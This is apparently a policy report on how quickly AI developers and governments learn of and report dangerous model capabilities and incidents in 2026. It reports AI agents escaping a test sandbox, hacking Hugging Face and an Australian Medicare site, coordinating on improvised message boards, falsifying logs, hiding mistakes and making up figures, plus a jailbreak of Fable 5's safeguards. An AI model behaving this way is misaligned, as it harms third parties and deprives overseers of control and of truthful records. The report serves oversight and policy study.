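Anthropic told the software's makers directly, so patching did not have to wait for the government. The government's role was to warn organisations that use the software but don't write it. Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest banks on 7 April, the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). If officials had waited for the answers due on 15 May, they would have warned the banks 38 days later.

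Scheduled reports are better suited to tracking the repairs than to announcing the discovery. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws the partners had fixed. Officials who want to know whether the number of unpatched flaws is falling can wait a quarter, and they need comparable figures at regular intervals.

### Three weeks in June

The export controls of June 2026 test a reporting calendar in a different way, because the entire dispute took place between two quarterly dates. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two forms of one model that it describes in a single technical document. Fable 5 has safeguards that block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. American and British government testers had helped attack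 Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

Amazon's researchers then found a way round those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After Amazon warned Bessent, Anthropic refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release.

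According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's concern in the same letter was possible misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. The letter may therefore have identified who might misuse the model without describing what they could do with it.

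In this case, a telephone call from a large customer came before any of the proposed reporting deadlines. Under a seven-day duty, a report would not have been due until 16 June, four days after the government acted, even if Amazon's researchers had made their discovery on the day of the release. A quarterly notice would have arrived on 15 July, 15 days after the controls had ended.

The information arrived quickly but was not reliable. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, also told the government that the Mythos models were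 "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported. They warned that removing good defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous.

The comparison with older models was worth making before the order, not after it. It didn't have to take long, since Anthropic said on 12 June itself that publicly available models could find the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen. A first report can be quick and incomplete, but officials who plan to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people should spend at least a day or two checking whether the finding is new.

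Reversing the decision took longer than making it. Lau and colleagues recount that White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts told WIRED might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He kept the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

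By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to help draft a common scale for their severity. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If officials had been using such a scale on 12 June, applying its first criterion would have led them directly to the comparison with other models.

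### A less forthcoming developer

Anthropic wanted officials to know about Mythos Preview. It offered them briefings, let government testers use the model and held back a general release. A quarterly deadline added nothing in that case, but it might have mattered a great deal with a secretive company. Suppose a developer had made the same discovery on 24 February, kept the model for its own use and told nobody. Under the BIS rule, it would still have owed answers by 15 May if BIS had promptly asked for its test results. With neither the rule nor a duty to report discoveries, officials might have heard nothing until a leak or an attack.

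The same developer would have to report within seven days only if it admitted that it had discovered something, but its quarterly report would be due regardless. This is a good reason to keep scheduled reports even where prompt reports are compulsory. Including new test results in the notice would cut the maximum delay from 121 days to 91.

The Mythos Preview case also concerns computer security, where a tester can confirm a flaw in hours and the software's maker can often repair it in weeks. A biological capability would involve different delays, since laboratory checks may take months and the human body can't be patched like software. If preparing a defence takes two years, a three-month delay uses only about an eighth of that time, but defenders may not have 91 days to spare.

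It is also unclear from the dates how much an extra three weeks in March would have helped. A senior official later called the model's preview and staged release a "red flashing light", and urgent calls went on around the clock for days, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. With written notice in early March, officials could have held those discussions before the leak and arranged access for CISA before the announcement. But they might equally have spent the three weeks debating whether to believe the notice.

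## Do developers notice and report in time?

Every deadline for reporting a discovery starts when the developer knows about it, so a legal deadline shortens only the time between noticing and reporting. If a company takes two months to notice what its model has done, officials hear about it after two months and a week under a seven-day rule.

Anthropic's staff saw what Mythos Preview could do soon after they first used it, so that case provides little evidence about slow discovery. OpenAI's 2026 cases are more informative. They involve *agents*, models that use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves. Most are incidents rather than test results, but some also gave the company evidence of abilities its tests had not measured.

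### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

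Hugging Face detected an AI-driven intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion that week and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's research systems prompted an investigation, and on 20 July its staff connected the alert to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

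OpenAI took eight days from 11 July to detect the agents' activity, one more to connect it with Hugging Face, and one more to tell the public. But its staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report it published the same day. The table shows the deadline for a seven-day report counted from each of these points.

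| What OpenAI's staff had seen | Date | Report due | Compared with 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 2 June | 39 days before |
| Security staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test | 27 June | 4 July | 7 days before |
| Staff opened a security incident and found that an intruder had taken over an internal service | 5 July | 12 July | 1 day after |
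| Staff connected the agents with Hugging Face | 20 July | 27 July | 16 days after |

On 27 June the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using one in May. A law would have to specify whether a company counts as knowing whatever any of its teams knows. New York's "reasonable belief" wording helps only partly, because OpenAI's staff had many of the facts but didn't draw the conclusion.

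One report did go out quickly. On 6 July, a day after opening the incident, OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a previously unknown flaw. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting such flaws. There was no similar routine for telling a government that a model had found the flaw and used it without instructions, which mattered more for national security.

OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Such rules could improve early warning more than a shorter legal deadline would. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened in this incident, so the system may be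 less good at catching behaviour nobody has seen before.

### What METR's investigation could establish

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking more for how the test's automatic scorer worked than for the answers.

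The three spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost every record they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the activity in May and OpenAI's own investigation. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not an independent check on when the company should have noticed.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They also disclosed that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

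### Which laws required a report?

Probably no American law required OpenAI to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, considered the four kinds of incident in the state laws. Only deception of the developer could apply, because nobody was hurt and the losses were limited. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI in a test that was not designed to provoke deception. But the company would also have had to conclude that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which was hard to establish.

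Arnold and Llerena object that a company must know a great deal about an incident before it can tell whether the law applies, when the purpose of a report is to find that out. California's emergency office reached the same legal conclusion. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The laws of New York and Illinois were not yet in force.

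Under the EU code, signatories such as OpenAI have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But the code may not have covered this breach, because the main model was never on the market.

If California's law had applied, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. A reporting duty would have mattered more with a less open company, or for obtaining details. A California report needs only a few basic facts, while OpenAI's technical account ran to 37 pages and the investigators' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

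Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report information that is likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. Unexpected results, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures would count. Under that test, OpenAI would have had something to report by early July. Arnold and Llerena would let most companies send a simple notice first and a full account after the emergency, and they think the timetable could be fairly relaxed even for an event like this one.

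A quick, confidential first notice, however, would let a government ask every other developer to check its own records the same day. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during tests. The timing suggests that OpenAI's news led the other companies to search their records, or at least to publish what they had found.

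### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament.

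| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office hears | About 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

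OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to disclose it. A duty to report within seven days of discovery would have brought the email forward by 22 days, to 19 August. Even a report on the day of discovery would have arrived nearly eight weeks after the breach.

The breach took so long to find because nobody was looking for it in June. OpenAI found it later, while reviewing billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government had also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would examine why its systems had not detected it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

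The 29 days are harder to excuse. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the government it had been "validating and investigating the facts". But Services Australia itself confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving the email, including a weekend and a day when the message sat unread. It could have done much of the validation in August if OpenAI had sent a short provisional notice.

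OpenAI had also written to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report software flaws, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Writing to such a mailbox is a poor way to tell a government that an AI agent has broken into one of its websites.

### Nineteen published cases

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaviour and a framework for tracking and disclosing future ones. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates for several of the six.

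| What the model did | Discovered in 2026 | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Put unrelated instructions into its summaries of a task | 9 August | 38 |
| Wrote instructions to itself to hide mistakes from the user | 9 July | 69 |
| Used an access key without permission, then made up the figures it had failed to find | 25 May | 114 |
| Uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it | 25 May | 114 |

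These figures measure only the time taken to tell the public, not the time taken to notice an incident. OpenAI may have informed some officials earlier. The oldest of the six cases dates from October 2025, more than ten months before publication, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the total had reached 19 by 16 October and that most of the cases came from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. A June case disclosed in October was at least three months old.

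The published list is also incomplete. California sued OpenAI on 16 November and stated in its complaint that the company had told the Attorney General's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is about four times as many cases as OpenAI had published by mid-October, though the two totals may count different kinds of event, and not all of the 80 were attacks on other companies.

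### Why companies hold back

OpenAI knew about one case for weeks without disclosing it. Its agents had used a German wiki as a message board in the spring, and the public learned of it in September from a Reuters investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that neither it nor the wider field had "a clear standard" for reporting such incidents (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

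The Next Web replied that OpenAI had signed up to a standard, the EU code. But the code's deadlines depend on serious harm, and the misuse of a wiki might not qualify. OpenAI had a fair point about the rules, but it could have published a short account without being required to.

Companies also have better reasons for caution. An early account may be wrong, and a detailed one may describe a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed yet. Records of a model's reasoning may also reveal how the company trained it. OpenAI limited METR's team to 30 direct quotations from such records for that reason.

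The risk of legal action may also discourage developers from reporting. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit concerns how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about safety, so it doesn't punish the company for reporting. But the complaint relies on OpenAI's own count of its failures, and other developers may decide it is safer not to count theirs. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that volunteers information gets more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, and they suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. That would suit a public summary, but officials would still need the companies' names in private so they could ask questions.

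### Abilities that tests miss

A test result can seriously understate what a model can do. The hacking test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, and before July no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, some of which turned out to be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Someone looking only at the scores would have seen the agents failing while they were taking over another company's servers.

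The tests also measured agents one at a time. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents, working together, reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and that they worked for a very long time. UK AISI's tests had already shown that an AI model can complete an attack once evaluators lift the limit on how much it may write. An evaluation of a single agent with a low output limit would miss both effects.

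Models can also reason about how an evaluation works in order to score better, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. OpenAI found a good deal of it in the July records. Some agents looked for ways to alter the logs of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated, so an investigator can't assume every log is accurate.

These agents' behaviour shows that models can work out what a test rewards, which a model would need to do to hide an ability. It is not evidence that models hide abilities by scoring low on purpose, because these agents were trying to score high. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it hiding an ability, but Nolan reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model reveals less about misbehaviour.

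### Models that only the company uses

The model that carried out most of the break-in was one of several that OpenAI began training in May and June. A few staff used it for research, and the company stopped all work with it on 25 July. Pre-release testing would have missed it, because it was never a candidate for release. The agent that entered the Medicare website was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it.

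Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most skilled users of their own models, and often to use them with fewer safeguards than customers get. They think the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. If so, a duty to report when a model is released will cover a shrinking share of what governments most want to know.

A developer can handle internal use responsibly when it recognises the danger. Fortune (2026) reported in August that after the unreleased Astra reached the critical cyber level, OpenAI paused some internal work with the model until security was stronger. The research model had not crossed any such announced threshold before July, and its work continued until the alert.

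### Staff who can speak to officials

Employees may know things that their company has not reported. Palisade Research asked BIS to open an email address where employees could report misleading company filings and other safety or security concerns, anonymously if possible. Companies would have to tell employees about the address and confirm that confidentiality agreements would not stop anyone from using it.

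SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new framework lets any employee flag a case internally.

A channel for staff to report to a regulator would have suited the wiki case, because people at OpenAI knew about it and the company had decided not to publish. It would have helped less in the Hugging Face case, because the staff who investigated on 27 June didn't think the problem was serious enough to stop a test, so they were unlikely to report it to a regulator. In the Medicare case, there may have been nobody to make a report until August.

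Interviews don't depend on an employee deciding to come forward. Palisade Research proposed that BIS interview staff from several teams every quarter about models' abilities, safety worries and expected developments. This might have brought together observations from different OpenAI teams in May and June. But 46 days passed between the first sighting and the break-in, so a quarterly round on a random date would have had only about an even chance of falling in that period. The interviewers would also have had to pick someone who had seen the agents and would think to mention them.

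If the few largest developers were interviewed monthly, at least one interview at each would have fallen within those 46 days. Interviews would cost more but take less of a company's time than monthly written reports, and an interviewer can ask what has surprised people lately without defining a reportable surprise.

### Evaluators with wider access

METR now argues for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants, including running the models involved, reading complete records, searching the training data for similar behaviour, and interviewing staff. The interviews would especially help establish when a company first had enough information to act.

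OpenAI chose to invite the investigators and chose the terms. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but called the terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted laws to compel cooperation when an incident is severe enough, and drew a comparison with the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Such laws seem right for the worst cases, since a company under suspicion shouldn't choose which dates the investigators examine.

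However, the work would take time even with full access. METR's team had about 1,300 very long records and more than 70,000 messages and files to analyse, and relied heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable. METR published its report 44 days after the attack ended. Such an investigation can explain what a company missed and help it notice the next case sooner, but officials still need someone inside the company to alert them.

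### Reporting progress in automating AI research

Some important changes inside a company have no date of discovery. If AI gradually takes over more of the research, no tester can name the day this became significant. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so even a careful study could not have shown when it passed a threshold such as 1.5.

Companies could argue for months about whether a model can "materially accelerate or automate" AI development, which is the trigger in Representative Moran's bill. Quarterly reports would avoid this argument. Each developer could give the share of research tasks that its agents complete alone, its best estimate of the resulting speed-up, and the method behind both. OpenAI already publishes some figures like these.

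Fist and colleagues want companies to share information about which research tasks AI can do, how far each company has automated its own work, and how it manages the risks. They point out that openness used to be normal. OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. They think commercial and strategic worries are manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the general technical trends already, but that new breakthroughs foreign rivals lack may be unsuitable for publication.

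That exception covers some of the information a government would most want early, which is another reason to keep the quarterly figures confidential. Such a filing would have shown officials which companies' models were changing fastest, and therefore where to send interviewers first, though it would not have revealed the break-in at Hugging Face.

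## Can governments use and share what they learn?

Whether information arrives through interviews, quarterly filings or seven-day notices, an official has to read it, judge it and persuade somebody to act. In April 2026 CISA knew about Mythos Preview for at least two weeks without being able to use it. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently before anyone in government had compared them with older models. Earlier reporting alone would not have prevented either problem.

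### Would more reports swamp officials?

Two of the trade groups that wanted fewer reports argued partly that too much reporting would cause problems for the government. CCIA (2024) wrote that quarterly filings would force BIS to review large amounts of information quickly. SIIA worried more about breadth than frequency, warning that "an overwhelming volume of data" could make the information less valuable to the bureau. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) didn't make this argument and based its request for annual reports on the cost to companies.

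The expected number of filings gives little reason to fear that officials would fall behind on reading them. At most 15 companies would have sent BIS quarterly notices, making at most 60 a year, or just over one a week. If officials spent as long reading the answers as BIS expected companies to spend completing the whole survey, three full-time readers could keep up. If BIS's estimate was ten times too low, about 28 readers would be needed, but people usually read a document much faster than a company can prepare one.

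Annual reports might even make the problem worse, because 15 long documents would arrive at once.

SIIA's own remedy was better than a longer interval. It asked BIS to limit the survey to what national security requires, which would shorten every report. It also wanted companies to be able to give open-ended answers to some questions, so that a company could explain, for example, that a safeguard is in its chatbot rather than in the underlying model. But explanations take longer to read than numbers and are harder to compare.

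People who can interpret a report are harder to find than people who can read it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), the longer study behind the FAS proposal, drew on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry and research. Some of them pointed out that a test designed for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's. An official who receives alarming results from two companies may therefore be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

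### What a coordinator can solve

To address overload, FAS's coordinator would sort the reports before passing them on. FAS budgeted for 15 staff, so even its highest forecast of 1,000 reports a year would give each person only a little more than one a week. Sorting therefore seems a good answer to the trade groups' complaint about volume.

But an agency would have to employ those 15 people. FAS acknowledged that BIS, its preferred home for the office, had neither the mandate nor the resources to coordinate, and shared little information with other agencies. FAS also considered CISA, which already runs a similar exchange for cyber threats, and the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Companies might be more willing to talk to the institute because its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is not a regulator.

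Some reports would also have no obvious agency to handle them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that existing agencies can extend their current work to cover biological or cyber risks, but that deception or autonomous action by a model fits less clearly within any agency's responsibilities. If OpenAI had reported its agents' improvised message board in May 2026, a coordinator would have had to decide who should deal with it. FAS's plan to give each type of risk a lead agency was meant to settle such questions in advance.

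The study lists many things a government could do after a report, including ordering tests of similar models, asking companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and warning allies. Officials can contact DNA companies and allies by phone, but they would need legal power over developers to order a test, and CAISI doesn't have that power.

A coordinator would also hold a collection of documents that foreign intelligence services would want to read. SIIA objected to BIS's plan to receive reports by email, noting that sending an encrypted file and its password in separate emails gives no protection once someone has broken into the inbox. It suggested a secure portal and an isolated system with tight access controls. More frequent reports would increase the need for such a system, because there would be more information to steal and it would be more current.

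### CAISI and UK AISI compared

CAISI and UK AISI do similar work with very different resources.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | $10 million to $15 million | About $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | 20 to 30 | More than three times as many |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Influence | Little part in the June decisions | Contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre |

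News organisations report different funding gaps between CAISI and UK AISI, mainly because they count CAISI's money differently. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year loan of $10 million, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's funding at one-eighth of UK AISI's. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. At $8 million a year, FAS's coordinating office would have used more than half of CAISI's funding, even by Transformer's higher figure.

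A larger budget would not let CAISI match industry pay, because federal salaries are capped. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to President Trump, puts the cap at $195,200 for most federal jobs and about $250,000 for a small number of senior posts. The median software engineer at the leading AI companies earns more than $500,000. The institute wants CAISI to have $50 million to $100 million a year and faster ways to hire. It also says intelligence agencies are increasingly asking the centre's few specialists for help.

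CAISI's staff are nevertheless widely respected, and include Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. But Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to them. UK AISI can't give developers orders either, so its greater influence must come from its money, staff and connections. As of July 2026, its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

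The technical documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their summer models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that CAISI found or shared less, but it may have given its findings to the companies or to other agencies privately.

Congress has considered modest support for CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it, the most that House rules allowed. A larger draft bill would authorise $100 million. The smaller bill would also commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department because the Commerce Department's main purpose, economic growth, could conflict with issuing warnings about a profitable product. The Energy Department, for example, has its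 own national security experts and supercomputers.

### A difficult year at CAISI

CAISI has lost two leaders since April 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

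CAISI also had little influence over the most important American decisions about frontier models. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's model and that his office seems to have tested it days before the export controls. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among business leaders and officials close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. CAISI was also only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6.

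CAISI was well suited to answer the question that the June decision depended on. Its staff could have tried Amazon's reported technique on Anthropic's older models to see whether they produced the same exploit. They already had agreements with the developers and experience running such tests. Faster reporting by Amazon or Anthropic would not have helped if nobody asked CAISI's staff what the report meant.

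In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could now soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The new arrangement could help with early warning because the testers would report directly to the people who made the June decisions. But CAISI is a small office with no permanent director and no basis in law, so it is in a weak position to give bad news to the officials it depends on. A law establishing CAISI and its duties would make it easier to deliver such news, and CAISI could still brief the White House.

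### Developers that owe no report

American reporting rules reveal little about what foreign companies are building. Under the BIS rule, for example, a Chinese company training a model in Beijing with its own staff would not have had to report anything. Apart from gathering intelligence, the US government's main option is to test a foreign model once it is available.

CAISI has become fairly quick at testing new models. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in the same month the Chinese company released it. The delay between release and assessment can be measured more precisely for CAISI's 2026 assessments.

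| Model | Developer | Released | Assessment | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | Tested in November 2025 | 24 at most, for the tests |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | Completed 8 July | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | Published 23 July, jointly with UK AISI | 7 |

CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May.

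The date for Kimi K3 comes from Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback.'* The date matters because, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot planned to make the model's weights free to download by 27 July. Before the release, Moonshot could cut off a user who was planning an attack, but afterwards anyone could run a copy that the company did not control. Defenders therefore had four days between the assessment and the planned release, enough time to circulate a warning but not to repair much.

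The joint assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if it was instructed to and given access. But neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. An official who had read only the finding about safeguards would have been more worried than the full results justified.

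Testing after release can also measure how far foreign developers are behind. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's general abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its cyber abilities resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, 108 to 135 days earlier.

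Officials need this figure to decide how quickly American companies should report. The longest delay under BIS's quarterly rule was 121 days, so a freely downloadable model could have reached the same level of cyber skill at about the time officials received the American developer's test results. The true gap is somewhat longer, because Anthropic had Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Opus 4.6 was also far worse at writing exploits than Mythos Preview, so how long others take to match the weaker model may be a poor guide to how soon they will match the stronger one.

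A quick assessment can miss things too. Khanna's letter cites researchers who found in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. Testing a released model also can't show what its developer is using internally. The America First Policy Institute suggests that CAISI help intelligence agencies decide what to look for in foreign AI development. This is probably the only way to get earlier warning.

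NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covered censorship as well as security weaknesses in these foreign models. Khanna complains that CAISI's latest evaluations leave out findings on propaganda and censorship, although the Trump administration told it in the AI Action Plan to study both and publish the results where appropriate.

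### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the President's new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, adds that testing continued internally. Officials had already made CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some people in the administration were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order was creating a new group to do what CAISI already did.

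Despite the halt, the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. For a time, Americans could read their government's view of what the best Chinese models could do, but not the more capable American ones. By November, the Associated Press was describing CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the National Security Agency's (NSA) role in testing and wanted the two agencies to work together. The executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so a civilian agency no longer makes the final decision about what outsiders see.

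Governments have good reasons to keep some findings secret for a while. For example, publishing a description of a new way to attack power stations would help attackers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that the government may want to be vague about frontier capabilities, at least temporarily, to give policymakers time to prepare. But it warns that public organisations can't respond to what they don't know about, and that too much secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding abroad.

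These reasons apply to particular findings, and most of them weaken with time. Reporting that a model found a software flaw does little harm once the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. A general halt also covers results that were never dangerous, such as how two models compare on standard programming tasks. CAISI could have withheld sensitive details and published the rest, as UK AISI does.

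### Publishing once a year, with updates

UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Such a report is useful for seeing the direction of progress across many skills, but its figures go out of date quickly. Within two months the institute had sharply raised its estimate of how fast models' cyber skills were improving, and by May new models had exceeded the revised estimate. An official who relied on the December report alone would soon have been badly misinformed, so the shorter pieces UK AISI publishes between these reports are at least as useful. They include tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it chose as candidates for the most capable freely downloadable model in cybersecurity.

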